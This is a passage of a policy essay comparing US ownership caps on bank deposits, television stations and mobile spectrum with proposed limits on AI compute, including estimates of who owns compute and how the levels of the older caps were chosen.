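# Ownership caps in banking, broadcasting and spectrum as models for limits on AI compute

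## What an ownership cap is, and the three American caps in outline

An ownership cap is a legal limit on how much of a resource or market one owner may hold, whether or not anyone can show that the holding does harm. United States law has used such caps in banking, television and mobile phone service. A 1994 law stops a bank from buying banks in other states if the purchase would leave it with over 10% of the country's deposits. Rules dating from 1941 limited how many television stations one company could own, and later what share of the population those stations could reach. From 1994 until the start of 2003, a mobile phone company could hold no more than a fixed amount of radio spectrum in any one area.

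Governments could also cap compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI systems, by limiting how much of it one entity may own, control or use. Engineers measure compute in chips, operations per second or total operations (FLOP). Nobody can yet observe how a compute cap would fare over decades, but some of the older caps have lasted that long and others did not.

### How a cap differs from merger law

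Under ordinary merger law, officials assess each deal separately for its effect on competition. The main American merger statute, the Clayton Act of 1914, forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, so to block one, they generally have to identify the market it affects and give evidence of likely harm there.

A cap needs no such evidence. Suppose a bank with 7% of national deposits wants to buy a bank with 4%, and the two have no branches in the same town. They compete for few customers, so officials have little basis for blocking the purchase under merger law. The deposit cap bars it anyway, because the combined bank would hold 11% of deposits and the limit is 10%. Under the *Riegle-Neal Interstate Banking and Branching Efficiency Act of 1994*, the Federal Reserve Board, which supervises the companies that own banks, "may not approve" an interstate acquisition that takes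 the buyer over the limit. The only exception to the national limit in that section is that the Board may approve the purchase of a bank that is in default or in danger of it.

Banks have to satisfy both the 10% cap and the antitrust laws. Congress specified in the same section that nothing in it affects the antitrust laws, so a purchase that leaves the buyer at 6% can still fail on competition grounds.

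*It's Time to Let Banks (Even Big Ones) Compete*, a 2006 essay from the Brookings Institution, argues against having the extra test at all. It says the national cap has "no rationale in antitrust law or economics" and calls on Congress to hold bank mergers to the standards that apply in other industries. That description seems right, but whether it counts against the cap depends on what the cap is for. If the only aim is good rates and service for depositors, a national percentage is a crude tool, since a merger can hurt customers in one city while barely changing the national figure. If the aim is to keep any single bank from becoming very large, merger law was never designed to do that.

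A cap also puts the burden of argument on the company that wants to exceed it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that licenses broadcasting and other private uses of radio, voted in August 2026 to repeal the television cap. In the final rule, the FCC (2026) calls the cap a "blanket prohibition" on deals that would take an owner past 39% of television households, and replaces it with case-by-case review, in which officials judge each deal against a general standard. Under the cap, a company that wanted to go higher had to show special circumstances and ask for a waiver, an exemption for that one transaction. After repeal, the burden falls largely on a deal's critics. Mondaq's *FCC Eliminates National Television Audience Reach Cap* (2026), a law-firm summary of the order, says opponents will need to show harm that comes from the particular deal and would not have happened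 without it. The FCC's "public interest" standard is broader than competition and includes matters such as local programming, but as in merger law, no fixed number decides the case.

### Rules that look like caps

A reporting threshold is also set as a number, but a firm that passes it only has to tell the government and may then keep growing.

Limits on a single training run, which are easier to mistake for a compute cap, restrict an activity. They set how much computation may go into training, or producing, one AI model. A company with a million chips could comply by training many models, each just under the limit, while a company that owns no chips could break the rule with rented ones. An ownership cap restricts how many chips a company may own, whatever it does with them.

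### Share caps and quantity caps

A cap can be a percentage of a total (a share cap) or a fixed amount (a quantity cap). The 10% limit on deposits is a share cap, the 45 megahertz limit on spectrum was a quantity cap, and television has had both kinds.

A percentage cap lets a company hold more as its industry grows, while a quantity cap stays fixed until the regulator changes it. If national deposits are $10 trillion (a round figure, for illustration), a 10% cap allows one bank to hold $1 trillion. If deposits grow to $15 trillion, the same cap allows $1.5 trillion. But when the government releases more spectrum for mobile phones, a 45-megahertz cap becomes a smaller share of the total, and a company at the limit must leave the new supply to rivals. In a fast-growing industry, a quantity cap therefore becomes tighter over time, and pressure to raise it is likely to build.

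A share cap is harder to apply than a quantity cap because the regulator needs a reliable figure for everyone's holdings, not only those of the firm in question. American bank regulators collect deposit figures from every insured bank, and the FCC relied on household counts from Nielsen, the audience measurement company. It is less clear how good a figure anyone could get for a country's or the world's compute.

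A cap can also count the wrong thing, as the television rule did for decades. A limit of twelve stations counts a station in New York the same as one in a small rural market, so an owner could grow very large by choosing the biggest cities. In 1985 the FCC added a percentage limit to address this, but it kept the station count until 1996, when Congress ordered the FCC to remove it.

### Deposits, licences and spectrum

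A bank deposit is money that a customer places with a bank and that the bank must repay on demand or at an agreed date. The bank lends out much of this money, so customers can lose their savings if the bank fails. Governments control entry to banking largely for that reason. The founders of an American bank need a charter from a federal or state authority, and they normally also apply for insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that repays depositors when an insured bank fails. *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026) notes that founders can generally make both applications at once under current procedures.

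Geographical restrictions were a further barrier. While the interstate banking bills were before Congress, the GAO, Congress's audit office, described the United States as the only major industrial country that placed such restrictions on its banks. The 1994 act removed most of them and introduced the deposit cap, which limited how much of the national market one buyer could take.

A broadcast licence is permission to transmit on a given channel from a given place for a term of years. Two stations on the same channel in the same city would interfere with each other, so an authority has to allot channels, which the FCC has done since 1934. Spectrum for mobile phones raises the same problem. A block of spectrum is a band of neighbouring radio frequencies that one licensee may use in a given area. The wider the block, measured in megahertz (MHz), the more calls and data it can carry. A newcomer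 cannot run its own mobile network without spectrum, even if it has plenty of money and engineers.

The caps were much easier to enforce because the state already controlled entry. Firms had to ask an official for permission, and each cap worked through that permission. The deposit cap requires bank regulators to refuse certain applications. The television rule forbids the grant or transfer of a licence that would take its new holder over 39%. *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission's Rules* (2026), the FCC's draft repeal order, quotes the rule in full. The spectrum cap applied to licensees, who held their licences from the FCC. A cap on compute would need a similar checkpoint or a substitute for one.

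### The three caps side by side

| | Bank deposits | Television | Mobile spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Year of origin** | 1994 | 1941 (station count); 1985 (audience percentage) | 1994 |
| **Unit** | Share of all deposits at federally insured institutions, affiliates included | Number of stations; later, share of US television households in the markets where the owner has a station | Megahertz held in one area |
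| **Level** | 10% nationally | 3 stations, then 5 (1944), 7 (1954) and 12 (1984); 25% of households (1985), 35% (1996), 39% (2004) | 45 MHz; 55 MHz in rural areas from 1999 and everywhere from February 2002 |
| **Who set it** | Congress | FCC; Congress directed the moves to 35% and 39% | FCC |
| **Status in December 2026** | In force | FCC voted to repeal it in August 2026; repeal takes effect on 11 January 2027; under challenge in two courts | Ended on 1 January 2003; case-by-case review, later with a screen, took its place |

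Congress enacted the deposit cap on 29 September 1994, as part of *Public Law 103-328* (1994). It took effect a year later for companies that buy banks in other states. A parallel limit covers mergers between banks based in different states, which the act generally allowed from June 1997. The act also sets a limit of 30% of the deposits in any one state, which the states may change. The national and state limits both concern deposits that a bank gains through mergers and acquisitions, as ILSR, a group that campaigns for local ownership, points out.

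The television cap is still law in December 2026 because its repeal does not take effect until January. The FCC adopted the repeal by two votes to one on 6 August, released the text on 1 October and published it in the Federal Register on 12 November. In its announcement, the FCC (2026) claimed that Congress had never withdrawn the agency's authority over ownership limits. Gomez (2026), who dissented, replied in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* that Congress had set this cap and only Congress could change it.

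That dispute is now before the courts. Shortly before Thanksgiving, a coalition of unions and nonprofit groups asked the Ninth Circuit appeals court to review the repeal, and then to suspend it during the review. Jacobson (2026), in *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion*, reports similar challenges in the District of Columbia from ATVA, an alliance that includes cable and satellite companies, and from NCTA, the cable industry's trade association. The FCC has scheduled a vote for 17 December on whether to turn its ownership limits within single local markets into "baselines" for case-by-case review, according to Legal 500's *FCC To Consider Ending Bright-Line Local Ownership Restrictions* (2026).

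### What each cap was for

Congress did not state the deposit cap's purpose in the section that created it. The usual account, which Brookings gives, is that lawmakers feared a rush of mergers would leave a few banks dominant once banks could operate nationwide. No bank was then close to the 10% limit, so the cap was a precaution.

The FCC names three goals for television: localism, viewpoint diversity and competition. Localism means that stations serve the communities where they hold their licences, and viewpoint diversity means that viewers can hear from separately owned sources. The two sides in the current lawsuits mostly agree on these goals but disagree about whether a cap still advances them. The FCC argues that networks can now reach viewers directly by other routes, and that larger station groups could bargain better with the networks and invest more in local programming. In Common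 Dreams' *Coalition Challenges Trump FCC Repeal Intended to Further Entrench Corporate Media Consolidation*, John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, one of the groups that sued, argues that an owner of stations in many cities can replace local reporting with programming from far away. He says the cap is meant to stop any one company from controlling "too much of what Americans see on TV". Only part of that concern is about prices, and ordinary merger law does little to address the rest.

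The spectrum cap had the most purely economic purpose. In 1994 the FCC was about to license a new generation of mobile services and wanted room for new operators. The agency later recalled, in its *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review* (2002), that it had feared companies with enough spectrum could shut out efficient competitors, raise prices or hold capacity back from the market. It also valued the simplicity of a fixed number, which let companies know in advance what they could buy.

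Spectrum is an input, and the FCC cared about competition in the phone service that companies provide with it. By 2001 the FCC was treating control of spectrum as only a partial guide to that competition, which it judged strong enough to let the cap expire. Compute is also an input. A cap on it would rest on the assumption that whoever holds the chips holds the power that worries people, and critics could likewise argue that control of chips is only a partial guide to that power.

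The three caps have fared differently. The national deposit cap is still 10% after 32 years. The spectrum cap lasted about eight years. The television cap has survived in some form for 85 years, but by the end of that period the FCC allowed an owner to reach many times the audience it could have reached with three stations in 1941.

A cap can also remain in law after it has weakened. Firms can evade it by keeping to the letter of the rule while holding more than its makers meant to allow. Governments can let it erode by raising the limit, adding exceptions, granting waivers or changing how holdings are counted. An owner could in principle reach 78% of American television households under a 39% limit, because stations in one frequency band are counted at a discount. What makes an ownership cap last, and what keeps it effective?

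## Limits on AI compute that have been proposed or tried

No government appears to limit the share of a country's or the world's AI compute that one company may own. Researchers have proposed other limits on compute, and the United States briefly adopted one that rationed exports of AI chips. Most of these restrict the size of a single training run or of a group of connected chips, but do not limit a company's total holdings.

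### Who holds AI compute

*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Google owned about 25% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Of a world total equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s, Microsoft owned about 17% (just under 3.5 million), Amazon 12% (about 2.5 million), Meta 11% (about 2.25 million) and Oracle 5% (just over 1 million). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any capacity they rented abroad.

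Epoch AI estimates that the combined share of the five American companies rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds up different kinds of chip by comparing their peak speeds. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 at peak, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million "H100-equivalents". Peak speed is only a rough guide to how much useful work a chip does, which varies with the task.

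It is harder to establish who owns the chips. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among the big technology companies, then adjusts the result based on what each has spent on equipment. Its final figures come from a model that draws many plausible values for each uncertain input. For Google's own chips, the middle estimate is almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Epoch AI places a significant minority of the world's chips in an "other" category.

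These estimates are good enough to identify the largest owners, but they would be weak grounds for ordering a company to sell because it held 10.4%.

Some of the largest users of compute own hardly any of it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025, whoever owned the chips:

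| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| **Google DeepMind** | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| **Anthropic** | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| **Meta Superintelligence Labs** | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| **SpaceXAI** | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are especially wide because outsiders can only guess how their parent companies divide chips among AI research, cloud customers and older products such as advertising.

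Turning these amounts into shares also requires choosing a total. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. Assuming a three-month delay, about 16 million were running; assuming six months, about 12 million were. OpenAI's compute was therefore about 9% of all chips sold, but 11% or 15% of those in operation. It would exceed a 10% limit on use only if the regulator measured its share against chips in operation.

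The totals come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which describes its estimates of developers' compute as tentative. The essay estimates that the five developers together probably use less than half of the world's operating compute, and it expects OpenAI and Anthropic's share to grow. In an illustrative calculation, the two start with 20% between them and their share grows by a third each year, reaching 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. The calculation assumes that chipmakers and cloud companies can keep up.

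### Limits on training runs and clusters

Most compute caps in the literature are safety measures. More training computation has generally produced more capable models, so several authors want to forbid training runs above a certain size.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should prevent the creation of AI systems that surpass people in all areas and act on their own. The chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes two caps for any jurisdiction that hosts AI systems. They would limit the total computation that goes into any output of a model to $10^{27}$ FLOP and the rate of computation to $10^{20}$ FLOP per second. Governments could adjust both figures, and developers would have to report any model above $10^{25}$ FLOP or $10^{18}$ FLOP per second.

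An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second in a number format common in AI training. The rate limit is therefore equivalent to about 100,000 H100s running at full speed on one system. At that rate, the system would use up its total allowance in just under four months. Neither cap limits how many such systems a company may run. On paper, OpenAI had enough compute at the end of 2025 to run about seventeen of them at once.

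Aguirre would build much of the enforcement into the chips. A chip could, for example, connect only to others on an approved list, or stop working when a licence runs out. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also uses the term "compute caps" for physical limits on the connections between chips. Such limits restrict the size of a cluster, a group of chips that work together, but a company could comply and still add compute by building more clusters.

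Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose much lower limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. The treaty would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit, and require approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP. It would cap further training of an existing model at $10^{23}$ FLOP. Two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, each took four or five times as much computation as the largest run the treaty would allow.

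The treaty would also require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed that limit. The restriction on clusters also reinforces the restriction on training, because a small cluster is slow. At full theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform $10^{22}$ operations and about two years to perform $10^{24}$.

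A company could still own a million chips under this treaty if it kept them in monitored facilities and used them for permitted work. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime based on the same treaty in which companies could go on running existing models. The draft does restrict ownership for countries that refuse to join. They would lose access to AI chips, and to the means of making them, wherever unsupervised use could lead to superintelligence.

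Concentration is partly an advantage for this kind of agreement. Barnett points out that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which makes it easier to track. A rule that spread chips among many more owners could make inspection harder, though perhaps not by much if the new owners kept the chips in the same buildings.

A compute limit could even protect a monopoly. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes using one to enforce a moratorium on advanced AI development by everyone except a single international body.

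*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining ceilings built into chips with licences, export controls and quotas on chip production. The quotas would limit the world's supply of compute, but one buyer could still take most of it.

Miotti and Wasil called one of their papers "An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap", but the word "cap" can mislead. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes proposals of this type as setting a threshold for training and regulating AI above it. Under Miotti and Wasil's treaty, governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold.

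*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four concentrate on ways to verify an agreement and leave the numbers open. The other four set these limits:

| Proposal (lead author) | Prohibited above | Licence or monitoring required above |
|---|---|---|
| **Al Ramiah** | $10^{25}$ FLOP | No figure |
| **Scher** | $10^{24}$ FLOP; $10^{23}$ FLOP for further training | $10^{22}$ FLOP; 16 H100s |
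| **Miotti** | $10^{27}$ FLOP; $10^{19}$ FLOP per second | $10^{25}$ FLOP; $10^{17}$ FLOP per second |
| **Aguirre** | $10^{27}$ FLOP; $10^{20}$ FLOP per second | $10^{25}$ FLOP; $10^{18}$ FLOP per second |

The strictest ceiling on a training run is a thousandth of the loosest, partly because nobody knows how much computation it takes to create a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and chose a low figure because they think it would be far worse to set the limit too high than too low.

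### Limits on a whole company

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) studied a limit much closer to an ownership cap. This "hardware cap" limits the combined speed of the AI chips that one researcher or developer may own and use. A cap of 5,000 trillion operations per second, for instance, would allow five H100s. The paper also considered a "FLOP cap", which limits the number of operations each developer may run in a given period. Its example is $10^{21}$ FLOP a month, which a single H100 at full speed would reach in about twelve days.

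Barnett examined whether such caps would slow the discovery of better training methods. This matters for safety because better methods let developers build an equally capable model with less compute, and so stay under a training limit. He listed 36 innovations used in two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, and estimated the computing power used for the experiments in each original paper. A cap of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow this kind of progress dramatically.

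The true requirements were probably higher than those in the published papers, which leave out failed experiments and often the later work of testing a method at scale. But researchers with fewer chips could have run smaller experiments or waited longer for results. The requirements of the more demanding innovations have been doubling each year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s.

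A cap meant to limit corporate power could be set far above any of these levels. A limit of 2 million H100s, about a tenth of the world total at the end of 2025, would be 250,000 times Barnett's example of eight. It would have allowed every experiment in his catalogue. Critics could still argue that a cap at that level would hold back the training of the largest models or companies' service to their customers, which Barnett did not study.

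An earlier proposal, from 2023, also applied to whole companies. Connor Leahy, the head of the AI start-up Conjecture, met members of the House of Lords and recommended a cap on the computing power that AI companies can use. His motive also seems to have been safety, since Semafor reported this as part of a wider effort to persuade British politicians of the "existential risks" of AI.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a system modeled on those that limit industrial pollution. Each year a governing body would give free allowances to every company that uses more than a set amount of computation. Each allowance would cover a quantity of electrical power, such as one megawatt, used for inference, the running of finished models for customers. Training would be exempt because they fear that a general cap would damage research. A company could sell unused allowances or save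 them for later years, and would face heavy penalties if it used more power than its allowances covered.

The number of allowances that company $i$ receives is

$$A_i = O_i \times B \times C_i$$

where $O_i$ is the computation it has recently used, $B$ is a benchmark for the power that each operation should need, and $C_i$ is an adjustment, normally equal to 1. If one company uses ten times as much computation as another, it receives ten times as many allowances. A company whose chips need 10% less power than the benchmark can perform about 11% more operations than it did before, or sell the allowances it has left over.

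This rewards efficiency but largely preserves the ranking of companies by size. The governing body could lower $C_i$ to punish monopolistic behaviour, which is the closest the scheme comes to limiting corporate power. The scheme does not strictly fix total power either. The paper predicts that the benchmark will fall each year as chips and software improve, but allocations also rise with use, so the total could rise or fall.

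Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies in their model use less computation under the scheme. Each company weighs the benefit of extra computation, which shrinks as it uses more, against a cost of $a$ per operation. Without the scheme it chooses

$$x^* = \left(\frac{k}{a}\right)^{1/(k+1)}$$

operations, where $k$ describes how quickly extra computation improves its results. If allowances trade at a price of $b$ per operation, $a + b$ takes the place of $a$. With $k = 1$ and $b$ three times as large as $a$, for example, the company halves its use.

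That result does not depend on the company's own allocation. A generous allocation makes a company richer, since it has more to sell, but does not change how much it computes. The proof shows that companies compute less when computation costs more, and a tax could have the same effect. The proof gives no reason to expect the largest company's share to fall. Bornstein and Bedi do worry about that share, and call the market for the most advanced AI an oligopoly. They hope that small, efficient companies will earn money by selling allowances, but a large company could buy those allowances and grow.

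### The AI Diffusion rule

The United States adopted one limit that applied to individual companies, although it concerned where they put their chips. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion rule, an export control on advanced AI chips. Close allies could buy the chips largely without restriction. Most other countries received an allocation, which in effect capped the quantity each country could buy. China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained barred from buying them.

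A large cloud company could apply for an authorisation to build data centres abroad without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, it had to keep most of its AI compute in the United States and allied countries, and could place only a small percentage in any one country with an allocation. These percentages were shares of the company's own compute, so a company that doubled its total could double what it held in each place. The 10% deposit cap, by contrast, is a share of the whole country's deposits.

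Like the older caps, the rule had a checkpoint, because exporters need the government's permission before they ship chips abroad. That requirement doesn't cover chips that American companies install at home, where the largest owners keep much of their capacity. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to comply with most of it, so nobody learned how they would have adapted.

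### A cap on one company's share

None of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would cap one company's share of national or world compute to restrain its power, though such a proposal may exist elsewhere.

The most likely explanation is that people who want to cap compute have been working on a different problem from people who worry about concentrated power. The first group mostly fears what AI systems could do, and a dangerous model is just as dangerous if its developer is small. Even Aguirre, who lists the concentration of power in a few giant companies among the risks of AI, proposes caps on systems, not on companies' holdings.

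Those who mainly fear the companies' power tend to propose other remedies. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) argues that control of computing infrastructure, data and models lets a few firms act almost as private governments. He calls for competition policy, public research capacity, easier switching between providers, and stronger rights for workers and users. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise recommends more competition among compute providers in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*.

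If a government applied the 10% limit on deposits to ownership of the world's AI compute, Google, Microsoft and Amazon would have been over the limit at the end of 2025, according to the estimates for that date, and Meta would have been narrowly over it. OpenAI probably used more compute than any other developer, but it would have been far below the limit because it rented its chips. A compute cap at this level would affect some of the world's richest companies from its first day, whereas the deposit cap did not stop any bank from making acquisitions when it began.

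## How the levels were chosen

No bank was near the deposit cap in 1994 because Congress chose a level almost three times the share of the country's largest bank, BankAmerica, which held 3.7%. A 3% cap would have stopped BankAmerica from buying any healthy bank in another state.

A legislature or regulator can base the level of a cap on the number of rivals it wants to keep in the market or on the size of the firms already there. It can accept whatever figure negotiating parties will agree on. It can also pick a round number without giving a reason, which seems to be what happened with the deposit cap.

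### 10% of deposits

In 1991 the Senate passed banking caps of 10% nationally and 30% in each state as part of a bill on deposit insurance, but the House did not. Congress enacted the same caps in 1994.

Robert Litan, the economist and former antitrust official who wrote the Brookings essay against the cap, searched the congressional record for an explanation of the 10% level and found very little. The Senate committee that handled the 1991 bill wrote only that interstate banking should not give large banks "undue financial power" in the country or in any state. It did not say how much power would be undue or why the limit should be 10%.

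The size of existing banks does not explain the cap either. In June 1994 BankAmerica was the largest bank, followed by NationsBank with 2.7% of deposits and Chemical Bank with 2.2%. If all three had merged, they would have held only 8.6%, still below the cap.

Litan concludes that Congress chose the limits arbitrarily. White had called the national limit "arbitrary and unnecessary" a year earlier, in the subtitle of *Riegle-Neal's 10% Nationwide Deposit Cap* (2005).

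Litan's main evidence is a comparison with merger law. American officials measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of five equal firms scores 2,000. Under the merger guidelines of the time, a market scoring above 1,800 was "highly concentrated". Litan calculates that firms in a market at that level would have shares of roughly 20%, twice the deposit cap.

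The stricter limit might still make sense if Congress had an aim that Litan considers, stopping banks from becoming so large that the government has to rescue them. But his figures suggest that 10% is far too high for that. The government had already protected uninsured depositors at banks with deposits of about $35–40 billion, or roughly $100 billion in 2006 dollars. In 2005, 10% of national deposits was about $600 billion. A cap low enough to prevent such rescues would have been below 2%, and eight institutions were already over $100 billion.

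Litan also argued that large banks had become much safer, which now looks wrong. Wachovia, the third largest on his 2005 list, was failing when Wells Fargo bought it, according to ILSR's *Market Share Caps*. The financial crisis strengthened the case for some limit on bank size, but not for 10% in particular.

ILSR argues that a 10% limit is too high because it could leave as few as ten banks controlling the whole system. It prefers a proposal from the economist Simon Johnson and two colleagues to limit commercial banks to 4% of American GDP and investment banks to 2%. At least ten banks were over those limits when ILSR wrote. ILSR believes breaking them up would return the industry to roughly its shape in the mid-1990s, so the limits are justified partly by the size banks had once been.

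American Banker's *Anti-Bigness Sentiment Keeps Deposit-Share Caps Alive* reported small banks' other arguments for the cap while BankAmerica and NationsBank were merging into a bank that was expected to hold 8.1% of deposits. Terry Jorde ran a bank with $25 million in assets in Cando, North Dakota, where no bank could hold more than a quarter of the state's deposits. She argued that a giant bank can afford to lose money until its small competitors are gone. Kenneth Guenther, of the community bankers' association, said that "political power follows economic power". Roger Ferguson, a Federal Reserve governor, saw no economic rationale for the caps and described them as a second line of defence that had more to do with perceptions of concentrated power.

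American Banker also found more banks per resident in states with low caps. North Dakota had one for every 3,642 people, while Michigan, which had no cap, had one for every 14,381. But a state with many small banks also has more bankers to lobby for a low cap, so the figures do not show that the caps kept those banks in business.

Litan doubts that large banks have unusual political power. Big companies often lobby against one another, and banks needed nearly two decades to overcome securities and insurance firms' opposition to mergers between their industries. Groups with many small members, such as the National Rifle Association, can be more influential than any bank. These examples show that a large bank does not always get its way, though it might still have more influence than is healthy.

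Someone who accepts the political argument still has to explain why the limit should be 10%. States could change the 30% limit on deposits within their borders, and they chose very different levels. By the end of 2005 the limit was 13% in Missouri, 20% in Texas and 40% in New Mexico, and four states had none.

Litan guesses that Congress may have chosen the national figure so that several banks of similar size could build national networks, after which it could lift the cap. By 2005 Bank of America had reached 9.6% and JPMorgan Chase 6.8%, so that point did not seem far off to him.

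### What a share cap guarantees

A better argument for 10% is available, although Litan reports no sign that Congress used it. Suppose no firm may hold more than a fraction $s$ of a market. There must then be at least $1/s$ firms, rounded up to a whole number. The cap also limits the concentration index. If firm $i$ has a share $s_i$, which is at most $s$, then $s_i^2$ is at most $s \times s_i$. Because the shares of all firms add up to 1,

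$$\text{index} = 10{,}000 \sum_i s_i^2 \;\le\; 10{,}000\, s \sum_i s_i = 10{,}000\, s$$

The index can reach this limit only when $1/s$ is a whole number and every firm is at the cap. When $1/s$ is not a whole number, the most concentrated market possible has as many firms as can fit at the cap and one more with the remainder. With a 30% cap, three firms could hold 30% each and a fourth 10%, which gives an index of 2,800.

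| Cap on market share | Fewest possible firms | Highest possible index |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 10 | 1,000 |
| **20%** | 5 | 2,000 |
| **25%** | 4 | 2,500 |
| **30%** | 4 | 2,800 |
| **39%** | 3 | 3,526 |

Under the guidelines of the 1990s, a market was unconcentrated if its index was below 1,000. A 10% cap is therefore about the highest that would keep a market unconcentrated however its firms merged. That would have been a reasonable basis for the number, but the cap allows a bank to pass 10% by attracting new deposits, which could push the index above 1,000. The risk was also remote, since the national index was below 150 in June 1994.

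### 45 megahertz of spectrum

The FCC did calculate the index for its spectrum cap, but only after a court had found fault with two related rules.

In 1994 the FCC was about to auction 120 MHz for new mobile services called Personal Communications Services (PCS). Two cellular companies already served each area, with 25 MHz each. The FCC set three overlapping limits. No company could hold more than 40 MHz of PCS spectrum in an area. A cellular company could buy only 10 MHz of PCS spectrum where it already operated, for a total of 35 MHz. And no company could hold more than 45 MHz of all mobile spectrum, including specialised mobile radio (SMR), which taxi fleets used for dispatch. The FCC later said it had regarded the 45 MHz cap as a "minimally intrusive means" of protecting competition.

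Several phone companies sued. Radiofone, a small cellular company, complained that it could not bid for a large licence in the one area where it was equipped to offer service. In *Cincinnati Bell Tel. Co. v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n* (1995), the Sixth Circuit accepted that Congress had authorised the FCC to restrict who could bid, but found almost no evidence for the restrictions the agency had chosen. The FCC had predicted that cellular companies would use new licences to suppress competition. The judges wanted support for that prediction, such as economic data or experience from a similar industry, and an explanation of why milder rules would not work. They also noted that the FCC's own earlier predictions had led to the two-company cellular market it now called uncompetitive.

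The court sent back the 35 MHz limit and the rule that treated a 20% stake in a cellular company as full ownership. It declined to rule on the 45 MHz cap because Radiofone had raised that issue too late.

The judges were applying the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. Congress does not have to meet that test, so it did not have to justify choosing 10% of deposits or 39% of television households as caps.

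In June 1996 the FCC abolished the 35 MHz and 40 MHz limits, kept the 45 MHz cap and published the calculations behind it. Its staff treated each company's share of spectrum as its share of the market, because nobody yet had data on how the new services would compete. They counted two cellular licences, three large PCS licences, three small ones and the holdings of the largest SMR operator:

$$(2 \times 25) + (3 \times 30) + (3 \times 10) + 10 = 180 \text{ MHz}$$

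The 45 MHz cap was exactly a quarter of this total, so at least four companies were needed to hold all the spectrum. The licence sizes raised that minimum to five, because each of the five largest licences covered 25 or 30 MHz and no company could hold two of them without exceeding the cap. The staff also assumed that the SMR operator would remain independent, which raised the minimum to six.

| Market in one area | Index |
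|---|---|
| **Two cellular companies, before PCS** | 5,000 |
| **The same, with one SMR operator** | 3,750 |
| **No cap: the cellular companies buy all the PCS spectrum** | 4,491 |
| **No cap: each cellular company buys 40 MHz and a newcomer buys 40 MHz** | 3,133 |
| **Every licence goes to a different company** | 1,343 |
| **Most concentrated case the staff considered under the 45 MHz cap** | 1,898 |

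The FCC had reason to expect the cellular companies to buy a great deal of spectrum if it let them. A company that earns high profits because it has few rivals may pay more to keep a newcomer out than the newcomer would pay to get in. An auction could therefore leave the market almost as concentrated as before.

These figures make a good case for having a cap, but a weaker case for setting it at 45 MHz. In the most concentrated case, the index was above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market. The FCC accepted this partly because it counted paging, satellite phones and even CB radio among customers' other options. If one of the cellular companies had bought the SMR operator, the index could have reached 2,083.

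A 45 MHz cap also does not stand out from the alternatives on the index. On the staff's assumptions, the maximum index value was 1,898 under either a 40 MHz or a 45 MHz cap. It would have been 1,651 under a 35 MHz cap, which two companies had asked for, and only 1,960 under a 50 MHz cap.

The 45 MHz cap makes more sense as the size of an existing firm plus some room to grow. A cellular company with 25 MHz could add two of the small PCS licences, which together came to 20 MHz. The FCC thought this would be more than enough for cellular companies to develop new services, while newcomers could still buy most of the PCS spectrum.

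The FCC had also chosen the number two years before it published the calculations. The Sixth Circuit had foreseen that the agency might return with better arguments for the same rules. But the agency did relax them somewhat, letting cellular companies buy 20 MHz of PCS spectrum in their own areas instead of 10.

### 39% of television households

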